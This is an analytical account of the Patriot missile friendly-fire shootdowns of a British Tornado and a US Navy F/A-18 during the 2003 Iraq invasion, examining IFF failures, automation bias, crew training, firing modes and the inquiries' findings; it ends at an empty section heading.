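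Identification was also a known weakness. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests as early as the 1990s had found communications problems when air defenses tried to tell friend from foe. The Army's briefing described exercises in which so many radars queried aircraft that their transponders became overloaded, and a friendly aircraft might then fail to answer its own side.

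MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to soldiers' abilities, had assessed Patriot since the mid-1980s. Hawley and his colleagues later reviewed its documents and found that the early assessments had concentrated on controls, displays and users' opinions. The methods hardly changed as operators went from running the system to supervising it. Test results showed signs of trouble, but officials tended to classify them as isolated training problems that units could fix later, and most went unfixed. The documents never mentioned Vincennes, although researchers on human error had discussed that case widely.

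In 1992 Hawley wrote, but did not publish, a paper on what automation research meant for air defense. He recalls that a warrant officer who helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything. The version he published with Mares and Giammanco in 2005 refers to the Iraq war, so readers cannot use it to check what he had foreseen in 1992.

His 1994 paper is a better test because he published it nine years before the shootdowns. In it, he warned that operators who mostly watch a computer lose awareness of the situation and, over time, their skills, and may then be slow to notice something abnormal and decide what to do. He also observed that military units trained people on automated systems much as they had on manual ones. The paper supports his claim to have predicted how crews would fail, but not his claim to have foreseen Patriot confusing aircraft with missiles,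 which he did not discuss.

As a possible remedy, Hawley was building a simulator for an Army contractor to test what he called flexible automation, in which operators choose which tasks to hand to the computer. For example, they might identify a track largely by hand and then let the computer carry out the engagement. This would have given crews an option between Patriot's two modes. Hawley was not sure that it would work. He cited a warning that operators can lose track of which mode a system is in, and a simulated air-defense experiment in which a computer aid gave people more time for urgent tracks but made them worse at handling less urgent ones. The contract ended for lack of money before he could find out.

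### Training to be fast

After 1991 the Army reduced operator training and the experience level of Patriot crews. Patriot's developers had expected automation to lower the need for training. Hawley argues that automation increases that need, since a supervisor must know how the computer reaches its answers as well as how to operate the equipment. His 1994 paper drew on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who had suggested that the first supervisors of automated systems were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work manually. Crews who started on Patriot would not have those skills unless someone taught them.

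Patriot crews trained largely through drills. They learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to pack up the battery and set it up at a new site, by completing a routine correctly. Inspectors then tested them on these routines, so a crew that performed well had good reason to think it was ready for war. The Army's board of inquiry later criticized this emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of judgment.

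Drills made sense because a ballistic missile leaves so little time that a crew has to know the steps without thinking. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) say that the ability to cope with surprises has to rest on a solid command of routine operations. They complain that the training stopped at those routines, gave crews too little feedback, had poorly defined standards, and did not prepare crews for a computer that might be wrong.

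The choice of targets narrowed the training further. The Army concluded in a briefing after the invasion that tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied." Government Executive reports that the Pentagon had also spent $3 billion since the Gulf War improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. An officer trained this way would respond quickly when the screen showed a missile but have less practice checking whether it was really an aircraft.

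The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the posts where that question mattered most, in both the battery's van and the battalion's command post. This weakened the protection that a second level of command should have provided.

The culture also discouraged crews from doubting the display. Hawley summarizes the message to crews as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Nobody corrected their belief that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, even though test results contradicted it. Much of this account comes from Hawley, who had opposed the Army's approach for years and had an interest in being proved right. But he drew on the board's findings and his own observations, and the Army's separate briefing supports his point about lost skills.

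According to Hawley, by the late 1990s the law required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but no one had clearly defined the phrase, and developers treated a person at the control station as enough to satisfy it. Hawley and colleagues later proposed a stricter definition, under which someone must think the problem through before deciding whether to shoot. A crew that had practiced only the steps of an engagement would not meet that definition, even in semi-automatic mode, where the crew fires the missiles itself.

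## The Patriot shootdowns of March and April 2003

US Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the invasion of Iraq. Hawley reports in his 2007 review that nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Between those two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

Almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a spokesperson for US Central Command, which ran the war, counted only 15 Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which Patriots destroyed nine and crews left six alone because of where they were going to land. Patriots shot down two of the coalition aircraft, or about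 one per 20,000 sorties, although the risk was higher for pilots who flew close to a battery. Crews could therefore be right about nearly every aircraft they watched even though two of their eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes.

### Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, tail number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23:48 UTC on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), it had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry worked in parallel and shared evidence with US Army investigators. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board's findings, which include eight contributory factors.

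The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it started descending toward the runway. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that many coalition aircraft could have met them.

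Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq had hardly any flying. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, said of the war in general that any aircraft over Iraq was "almost by definition" American or British, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. An officer who considered where an Iraqi anti-radiation missile could have come from would have had reason to doubt the symbol. The classification criteria were written for use anywhere in the world and did not account for how few aircraft Iraq was flying.

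The crew checked the track by IFF and, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, queried it again before firing. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, so the repeat query relied on the same broken equipment. The board thought the most likely cause of the fault was a power supply failure of a kind that might not show up in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission.

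Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes may not have saved the aircraft, however, because they would have helped only if Mode 4 had failed by itself. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

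Better evidence of the aircraft's identity existed outside the battery. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and the other aircraft in the pair, according to The Cove, had a working IFF. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

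The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters and had no shared picture of the sky, not that it fired by itself. FlightGlobal's account could be misread on this point because it says the battery was restricted to "autonomous mode" and gives this as the reason the system misclassified the jet. The Tornado's descent would have fitted the same broad criteria in a connected battery. The missing links mainly deprived the crew of evidence that could have contradicted the system's classification.

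The British summary states that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, but it does not say which firing mode was selected. Central Command also concluded that the crew fired, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the crew fired on the computer's recommendation. These accounts are consistent with semi-automatic operation, with a person in the loop.

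Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders looked for a way to let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode", so batteries must already have been using that mode. He also says the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which suggests that a crew could let the computer fire at one type of target and decide for itself whether to fire at another. A person most likely launched the missile that killed Main and Williams, whatever the battery's setting for ballistic missiles was that night.

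The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports slightly less time, with up to 50 tracks on the screen, and says the battery fired when the jet was 25 kilometers away. The Cove gives three minutes from the first classification to the destruction of the aircraft. These figures are compatible if the three minutes include the repeated query and the interceptor's flight. The tactical control officer in the van was responsible for the decision, and the rules of engagement allowed firing in self-defense without anyone else's approval. The operators were newly trained, and the battery had successfully engaged a real ballistic missile the day before, which probably did not make them more suspicious of the display.

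The board thought that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, since the system would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. A jet approaching a runway levels off or turns, whereas an anti-radiation missile keeps coming, so the crew could have checked the system's classification by watching the track for longer. But if the target had been a missile flying at 600 meters a second, a 20-second wait would have let it come 12 kilometers closer, leaving it 13 kilometers away and the crew with little margin if the interceptor missed. Waiting would have been hard for people who believed they were the target, especially when their training, as the board noted, had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

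Several other remedies did not depend on what anyone decided in that minute. The air traffic procedures could have kept returning jets away from the areas the Patriots covered, but the people who wrote them had not taken the batteries' positions into account. There was a procedure for flying home with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. In *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre notes that earlier testing had found this classification problem, so the Army could have dealt with it before the war.

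Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and finding no negligence by the crew. The board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the lack of a reply should only have left the aircraft unidentified. The system classified it as a missile because the criteria were broad.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

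On Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, an F-16 on its way to a mission near Baghdad fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar. Nobody was hurt. FlightGlobal dates this to 25 March, but Central Command and a defense official both placed it on Monday.

Much less is known about the Patriot side of this incident. Central Command said the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), a web post that quotes the Washington Post, adds that the battery "prepared to fire." Neither account specifies whether the computer had classified the F-16 as a missile, as happened with the Tornado, or as a hostile aircraft.

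The situation looked simpler from the cockpit. A radar searching the sky sweeps across an aircraft at intervals, but one about to guide a missile has to follow the aircraft closely. A receiver on board warns the pilot when this happens, which means that a missile may be seconds away. IFF helps the battery identify the aircraft but gives the pilot no way to identify the radar. This pilot was over Iraq, where he expected Iraqi radars, and he was flying an F-16CJ, a version equipped to attack them.

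According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot had not known the radar he fired on was a Patriot's. Other pilots were less apologetic. One complained that the Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad that they now had one radar fewer. These pilots had stopped treating friendly radars as harmless because they knew that a Patriot had destroyed a Tornado the day before. Learning that a radar was American would not have made its lock much less dangerous. Mistaken identity is still the likelier explanation for this shot, since the unapologetic comments came from pilots who had not fired it.

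The checks the Patriot crew could have made, and the time they had, depend on whether they were at their consoles. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was watching the track or able to stop a launch, and the F-16 pilot was the only person who intervened. StrategyPage gives no source for this. It says nobody was hurt because the crew had taken cover, but an unnamed defense official in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) gave a simpler reason, that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. StrategyPage's account may be true, but it is weak evidence that the crew had left their consoles.

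The pilot had seconds to decide for himself. Like the Patriot crew that had fired on the Tornado, he acted in self-defense on the evidence of a single sensor. A reliable map of the Patriots' positions, or a controller who could tell him that the radar was friendly, might have stopped him. The British board found the same lack of coordination when it criticized routes drawn up without regard to the batteries.

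The incident also bears on how long a battery can wait before firing. An anti-radiation missile struck a Patriot site, as the crew in Kuwait had feared would happen to theirs, and damaged the radar. This suggests that a crew with doubts may be weighing the loss of a radar, rather than their own deaths, against the lives of two airmen. However, the radar happened to stand apart from the crew, and one case does not prove that the next hit would be harmless.

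### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot. Hawley describes how batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

There had been other warnings. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a report for the Texas television station CBS 11, described a Patriot battalion he had lived with in Kuwait before the invasion, the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery. Its soldiers told him that they had never seen anything like the false missile tracks that appeared on their screens there. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's maker, burst into the command post shouting "Don't shoot!", and the soldiers said afterward that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Crews could not practice on the false tracks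 because Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them. A battery in Jordan had run into the same problem, but an internal Army report later acknowledged that nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

The battalion's Echo Battery also received a misleading account of the Tornado shootdown. It first heard that the two dead airmen were at fault, and the press then reported that they had failed to switch on their IFF. The British board later rejected this. A crew that believed it would have concluded that pilots needed to be more careful, and would have missed the useful lesson that Patriot could display a jet as a missile.

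In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, also named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April (shortly after midnight on 3 April in Iraq), he and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

Central Command published only a summary of its inquiry, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile headed for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Riggs's unnamed sources identify this second battery as Echo. Its screen displayed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on Echo's own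 position, and a symbol meaning that several batteries were tracking the missile. The track looked unlike any false track the crew had seen.

According to Central Command's summary, the agreement between the batteries made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile." That confidence was justified only if the batteries were unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. As a hypothetical example, if each of two radars displays a false missile on one occasion in 100 and their errors are independent, both will do so on one occasion in 10,000, and a second report is excellent evidence. But if whatever misleads one radar has an even chance of misleading the other, both will display a false missile on one occasion in 200, and the second report is only a fiftieth as strong as evidence.

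There was good reason to suspect a shared cause, such as the electromagnetic interference that Hawley blames for the false track. Theodore Postol, an MIT critic of Patriot's 1991 record, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together may have picked up each other's radar signals and generated false targets, which the system then associated with real aircraft nearby. If he was right, the neighboring battery that seemed to confirm the missile may have helped create the false track.

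According to Central Command, operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile, while Hawley said the track had no object behind it and the F/A-18 happened to be nearby. The crew could open a display of a track's details, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. This display should have exposed the mistake if Central Command was right, but might only have repeated the error if Hawley was. According to Riggs, the missiles launched before anyone could look.

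Riggs's sources describe an officer in the battalion command post acting with seconds left before the predicted impact, after being told of further confirmation of a launch. Sources disagree about what he did. The Washington Post, following Central Command's summary, reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, and the batteries, which were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, then fired without any further order.

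Hawley is probably right about the wording of the order. He had read documents from the official inquiries, and Riggs's sources had described the same order, to bring the launchers up, more than a decade before Hawley's account. Central Command's summary may have described the order by its effect. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry also found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not specify them.

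### Why the standby check failed

The same order to bring launchers to ready had different effects depending on a setting in the batteries' vans, as the table shows.

| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system waits for an operator to authorize the shot |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires at a qualifying track unless an operator stops it |

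In semi-automatic mode, readying the launchers only prepares them to fire, but in automatic mode, with a ballistic missile already on the screen, it amounts to deciding to fire. Hawley thinks that the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. Commanders had in effect made launcher status, rather than the firing controls, determine whether the batteries fired, but the order to ready the launchers still sounded like a precaution.

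The check also used up the time for a veto, which ran out while the launchers were still on standby. By the time they were ready, the track had already met the conditions for firing, and the first available launcher engaged it. The tactical director may have expected time to look again after giving his order, but that time had already passed.

Standby also gave the crew no new information about a track. Hawley mentions no specific check that a commander had to make before readying the launchers, and nobody made the obvious one, which was to open the track's details. The safeguard therefore depended on someone choosing to pause when pausing felt most dangerous. With a vague track, the launchers would have stayed on standby, but White's aircraft had produced a very convincing track, so the crew readied the launchers.

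Keeping the launchers on standby and switching the batteries to semi-automatic would have preserved the check, because a launch would then have needed a separate act after the order. This would have delayed the response to a real ballistic missile by seconds. It also might not have prevented a shootdown, since the crew in Kuwait seems to have had that extra step and fired anyway. A simpler change would have been to require the crew to repeat the battery's firing mode aloud before readying a launcher. One rehearsal with a false track might have revealed the problem.

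The battery fired two PAC-3 interceptors, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it directly. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed on the F/A-18. Postol noted that interceptors in the 2003 shootdowns had made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets, which fits Hawley's version better than a shot aimed at White's aircraft from the start. Postol took the corrections as a sign that something was also wrong with the homing. Because the seeker scanned the sky independently of the radar, it could have served as a last check on the radar's mistake, but it was designed to find a target to hit.

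The screens in the van showed the supposed missile as destroyed. According to Riggs, the crew celebrated while the wreckage of White's jet fell into a lake.

The other F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. About 100 miles to the south, it changed on Alpha Battery's screen from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but being farther back gave them more time, and they held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did not fire. The sources believed these were also friendly aircraft.

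If these accounts are accurate, they are the best evidence of what would have saved White. Alpha had time and used it to check the track's data. Echo's crew had learned overnight to expect false missiles, and so acted differently with the same equipment and less outside help than before. Warning crews earlier, using what the Army already knew from Jordan and Kuwait, might have had the same effect. But this evidence has a serious weakness. Riggs had left Echo Battery by then, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the accounts cannot be checked against a record of what the screens showed.

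### The Air Force takes away the authority to fire

After White's death, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

The order would have prevented the Tornado shootdown if someone in the Air Force had recognized the aircraft, because the battery fired under its right to defend itself. It also gave the decision to people with a wider view of friendly traffic. But a ballistic missile seldom leaves time to ask permission, so Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of the fight.

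This turned out to do no harm. Patriot fired no more missiles during the invasion, and Iraq, luckily, sent no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping. But the Air Force could not have known that in advance. Iraq had launched at least 15 ballistic missiles in the first two weeks, and Patriot's first success, on 20 March, had protected an assembly area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

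The war's small record supports a narrower restriction. Patriot crews engaged ten supposed ballistic missiles and were right about nine. By the firing rule set out earlier, a shot with that success rate is worthwhile if letting the missile through would do more than a ninth of the harm of killing a friendly pilot. A missile headed for thousands of soldiers easily meets that condition. The only supposed anti-radiation missile the crews engaged was the Tornado. Banning self-defense against anti-radiation missiles, but not against ballistic ones, would have ruled out that engagement and still allowed the nine correct ones.

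But that rule would not have saved White, because his aircraft appeared as a ballistic missile. The nine-in-ten record also leaves out the many false tracks on which crews held their fire. False missiles were still appearing the next day, and until someone explained why, the Air Force had some reason to distrust every shot. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept the authority for any Patriot shot.

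## What the inquiries found about why Patriot crews did not intervene

Accident boards reconstructed the two Patriot shootdowns minute by minute, and two other groups examined what had made them likely. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts advising the Pentagon, worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon. In the summer of 2004, the Army Research Laboratory sent a team to investigate. It included Hawley, who had argued against Patriot's automatic mode since the system's early days. Both groups concluded that the crews had largely done what the Army had trained them to do.

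### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The task force's full report is classified. In the public summary, the Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's defense against Iraqi missiles a substantial success and attributed the friendly losses to weaknesses in identification, in the shared picture of the sky, and in how crews operated the system. It warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, and it did not link each weakness to a particular shootdown.

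Mode 4, the encrypted IFF, "performed very poorly." The task force was not surprised, because the system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, but its members were puzzled that nobody had mustered the support for a lasting repair. The Senate Armed Services Committee had similarly complained in 2003, according to Government Executive, about slow progress on "longstanding" needs for telling friend from foe. The task force wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode 4 and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would also protect a pilot who did not know that his transponder had failed.

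A working transponder would have saved the Tornado but might not have saved Lieutenant White. If Hawley is right, the missile track in White's case had no object behind it that could have answered a query. The Defense Science Board also notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Crews therefore had little reason to fire at a track labeled as an aircraft, friendly or not, and the most important mistake was classifying the tracks as missiles.

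The task force also found that people tended to assume that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships shared data and had the same picture of the airspace. In its view the military was a long way from that, and "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone." That description fits the battery that shot down the Tornado. But the batteries in White's case did share data with each other, which made them more confident that a false missile was real. A better network would have helped White only if it had added a source without the same error, such as an AWACS crew who could see a Navy jet on its way home.

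The task force's third criticism comes closest to explaining why nobody intervened. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic," and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force concluded that operators needed more involvement and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

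### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong so often

Two of the eleven US engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. Even a very accurate classifier could have produced that figure, because Patriot's radars tracked far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

The Defense Science Board wrote that possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units were "in the millions," so even very improbable failures could lead to a shootdown. The estimate probably comes from multiplying 41,000 sorties by the roughly 60 American and allied Patriot units, which gives about 2.5 million. This calculation counts every aircraft once at every unit, although many never flew near most of them. But a unit may also judge the same aircraft repeatedly as its course and height change.

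As an illustration, suppose there were two million observations of friendly aircraft, and the classifier mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations. It would give two false alarms. If it also recognized all nine real missiles, crews would see eleven alarms, two of them false. In general:

share of alarms that are false = (N × f) ÷ (N × f + A × d)

Here N is the number of observations of friendly aircraft, f the chance of a false alarm at each one, A the number of real attacks, and d the chance of detecting each attack. With the numbers above, 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18 percent, of alarms would be false, even though the classifier would have raised only two false alarms in about two million judgments.

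The same classifier would look very different in another war:

| Real missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

Crews needed to know what share of the alarms were false, which depended on how many missiles Iraq was firing. An operator would be right to trust the alarms almost without question in a war with 900 missiles, but not in a war with nine. An instructor who told crews that the system almost never misjudged a friendly aircraft could have been correct across two million observations, even if many of the alarms were false because Iraq was firing few missiles.

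By the same calculation, anti-radiation alarms deserved more suspicion than ballistic ones. Few Iraqi aircraft were flying to carry anti-radiation missiles, so A was close to zero for these alarms and nearly all of them would be false, however good the classifier. The combined figure of 18 percent hides this difference.

The one-in-a-million rate is illustrative, chosen to give two mistakes in two million observations, and was not measured from Patriot's performance. The real errors were not spread evenly, because a jet that descended toward a battery without answering IFF was much more likely to cause an alarm than one cruising past. Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. If each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two in eleven would be consistent with a long-run rate from about 2 to 52 percent.

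An independent check could greatly reduce the share of alarms that are false. If IFF cleared 95 percent of the friendly aircraft that the classifier mistook for missiles, the two false alarms in the example would fall to an average of 0.1, and only about 1 percent of the remaining alarms would be false. That supports the task force's call to fix Mode 4. But a second IFF query was not an independent check on the Tornado, because the computer had already used the Tornado's failure to reply to IFF as evidence that it was a missile.

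### The Patriot Vigilance study

The Army Research Laboratory study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of Army air defense. He asked how to keep crews vigilant through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He told the researchers that Patriot operators lacked vigilance, did not understand what their displays showed, and had an "absolute trust in automation."

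According to Hawley's 2007 review, the team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people in the Fort Bliss area, and observed Patriot training and operations. They briefed Vane in October 2004. He wanted to know how Army air defense had reached a point where such accidents were almost bound to happen, not to have the shootdowns analyzed again, so they traced a chain of causes back to Patriot's design.

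The chain of causes starts with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation." Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. They paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and computer would be together. On Patriot, one of those tasks was noticing when the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

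When operational tests revealed misclassified tracks, developers looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence. Crews did not know about the problem, and the Army trusted the system after 1991 and relied on drills and inexperienced operators. According to Hawley, these factors had made crews prone to automation bias by 2003.

Several links in this chain are well supported. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" to entrust to crews with so little training. The Defense Science Board's task force, which finished its work before Hawley's team briefed Vane, also concluded that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

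Hawley's study traced causes backward from two failures, so it can't establish how much each cause contributed. Crews with the same training and habits also made nine correct engagements. Vane had supplied much of the diagnosis when he requested the study, and Hawley had held a similar view for more than a decade. Hawley's description of his method does not mention interviews with the crews who fired.

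"Vigilance" is also an odd name for the problem. Both crews were watching their screens and noticed the track, but they lacked a reason to doubt the label and a way to test it.

The crews may also have lacked time. In the Tornado case, the British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says less than 10 seconds. The minute is probably the better estimate, because the board investigated the accident and Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. His figure might cover only the last stage of the decision. If the crew did have less than 10 seconds, better training in skepticism would have made little difference unless they could already see evidence that contradicted the system's label.

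### How often crews overrode the system

The public record can't establish that Patriot operators rarely overrode the computer. It counts only shots, including the two crews' shots at friendly aircraft, and every shot is by definition a case in which nobody stopped the engagement in time. Vane's phrase about absolute trust suggests that overrides were rare, but the record can't confirm it.

Calculating how often crews overrode the system requires knowing how many times it mistook a friendly aircraft for a target or showed a target where there was none, and how many of those times the crew held fire. Neither the Defense Science Board's summary nor Hawley's accounts give these totals. The only public reports of crews holding fire on false missiles come from the unnamed soldiers who spoke to Riggs, the Texas television reporter.

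How often crews held fire on false targets depends on which incidents one counts. If one counts only the two mistaken shots, the rate is zero of two. Adding the soldiers' accounts of Alpha Battery, which held fire on one false missile, and Echo Battery, which held fire on 15 the next day, gives 16 of 18, or 89 percent. But Echo's 15 tracks appeared together and probably had a common cause. If one counts them as a single event, crews held fire in two of four. These figures come from a few remembered incidents and can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole war.

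In automatic mode with the launchers ready, a Patriot crew had to stop the system to prevent a mistaken shot. With the launchers on standby, the crew could do so by taking no action. A useful count of crews' firing decisions would therefore record the firing mode and the launchers' status for each one.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they had been assigned to defend. Crews are therefore not known to have made the opposite error of holding fire on a real threat in those cases. They may have recognized real missiles well, or they may have fired at nearly everything that looked like one. We cannot tell which without a count of false alarms, which is missing.

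### The reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director in White's case, who had ordered the launchers to ready. The board concluded that he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the missiles launched, and faulted him for not doing so. In his 2017 account, Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias," the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it.

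Hawley argues that the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do, and that the launch crew did not know they had hit an F/A-18. The director probably had not meant to start the engagement. An unexpected launch might have alarmed him, but it gave him no reason to destroy the interceptors if he believed that a ballistic missile was about to hit his soldiers.

The board's case against the officer had some merit, because a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight and the track's details might have revealed that its speed was wrong for a ballistic missile. But evidence on a console may not be obvious to someone who has seconds to act and no practice in looking for it. This is a better reason to change the training than to punish the officer, and the board's own criticism of the crews' training makes its recommendation harder to defend.

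One way to test for hindsight bias would be to give comparable officers the same displays and few seconds without telling them how the case ended. If most aborted the engagement, the board was right about what a competent officer would have noticed. Hawley describes no such test. If Riggs's sources were right that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, it would have been hard to reconstruct what the director could see.

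Hawley told the senior officer who had led the inquiry that research on human performance supported the board's conclusions and recommendations. He did, however, object to blaming one person for a weakness the board had found throughout the system.

When Central Command released its own summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted," although investigators had found violations of launch procedures. The release took more than 20 months because General John Abizaid, the head of the command, had asked for a review of the findings. The spokeswoman did not know how the review had ended, and Hawley does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand. White's father, Dennis, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and wanted no punishment.

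### More control by operators who may not be reliable

Hawley quotes unclassified extracts from the Defense Science Board's full report. In them, the Board recommends moving Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises," meaning events they haven't been warned about. In 2004, Hawley's team similarly recommended that the Army develop more expert crews and redesign the roles of crews and commanders so that soldiers made the firing decisions.

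By 2017 Hawley was "no longer sure" what adequate training meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He placed such systems on a "dangerous middle ground," where the automation is not reliable enough to run alone but does so much that people struggle to step in when it fails. He expected mistakes like those of 2003 to remain possible for the foreseeable future, but he still thought defending against a large missile attack required a high level of automation.

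More operator control could help or do harm, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that crews check every alarm, stop 90% of the false ones, and wrongly stop 5% of real engagements. With the 2003 mix of two false alarms and nine missiles, they would spare 1.8 aircraft on average and let 0.45 missiles through. With two false alarms and 900 missiles, they would still spare 1.8 aircraft but let 45 missiles through. A poorly trained crew that stopped half of all alarms at random would do badly even with the 2003 mix, sparing one aircraft on average but letting 4.5 missiles through.

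The Defense Science Board's proposal therefore depended on better crews as well as on giving them more control. The Board also expected future wars to be harder because crews would have to engage aircraft and missiles at the same time. Operators would have more to check and less time to check it. A workable system would have to let them supervise doubtful tracks closely and leave clear ones to the computer. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing and did not allow this.

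### The first round of changes

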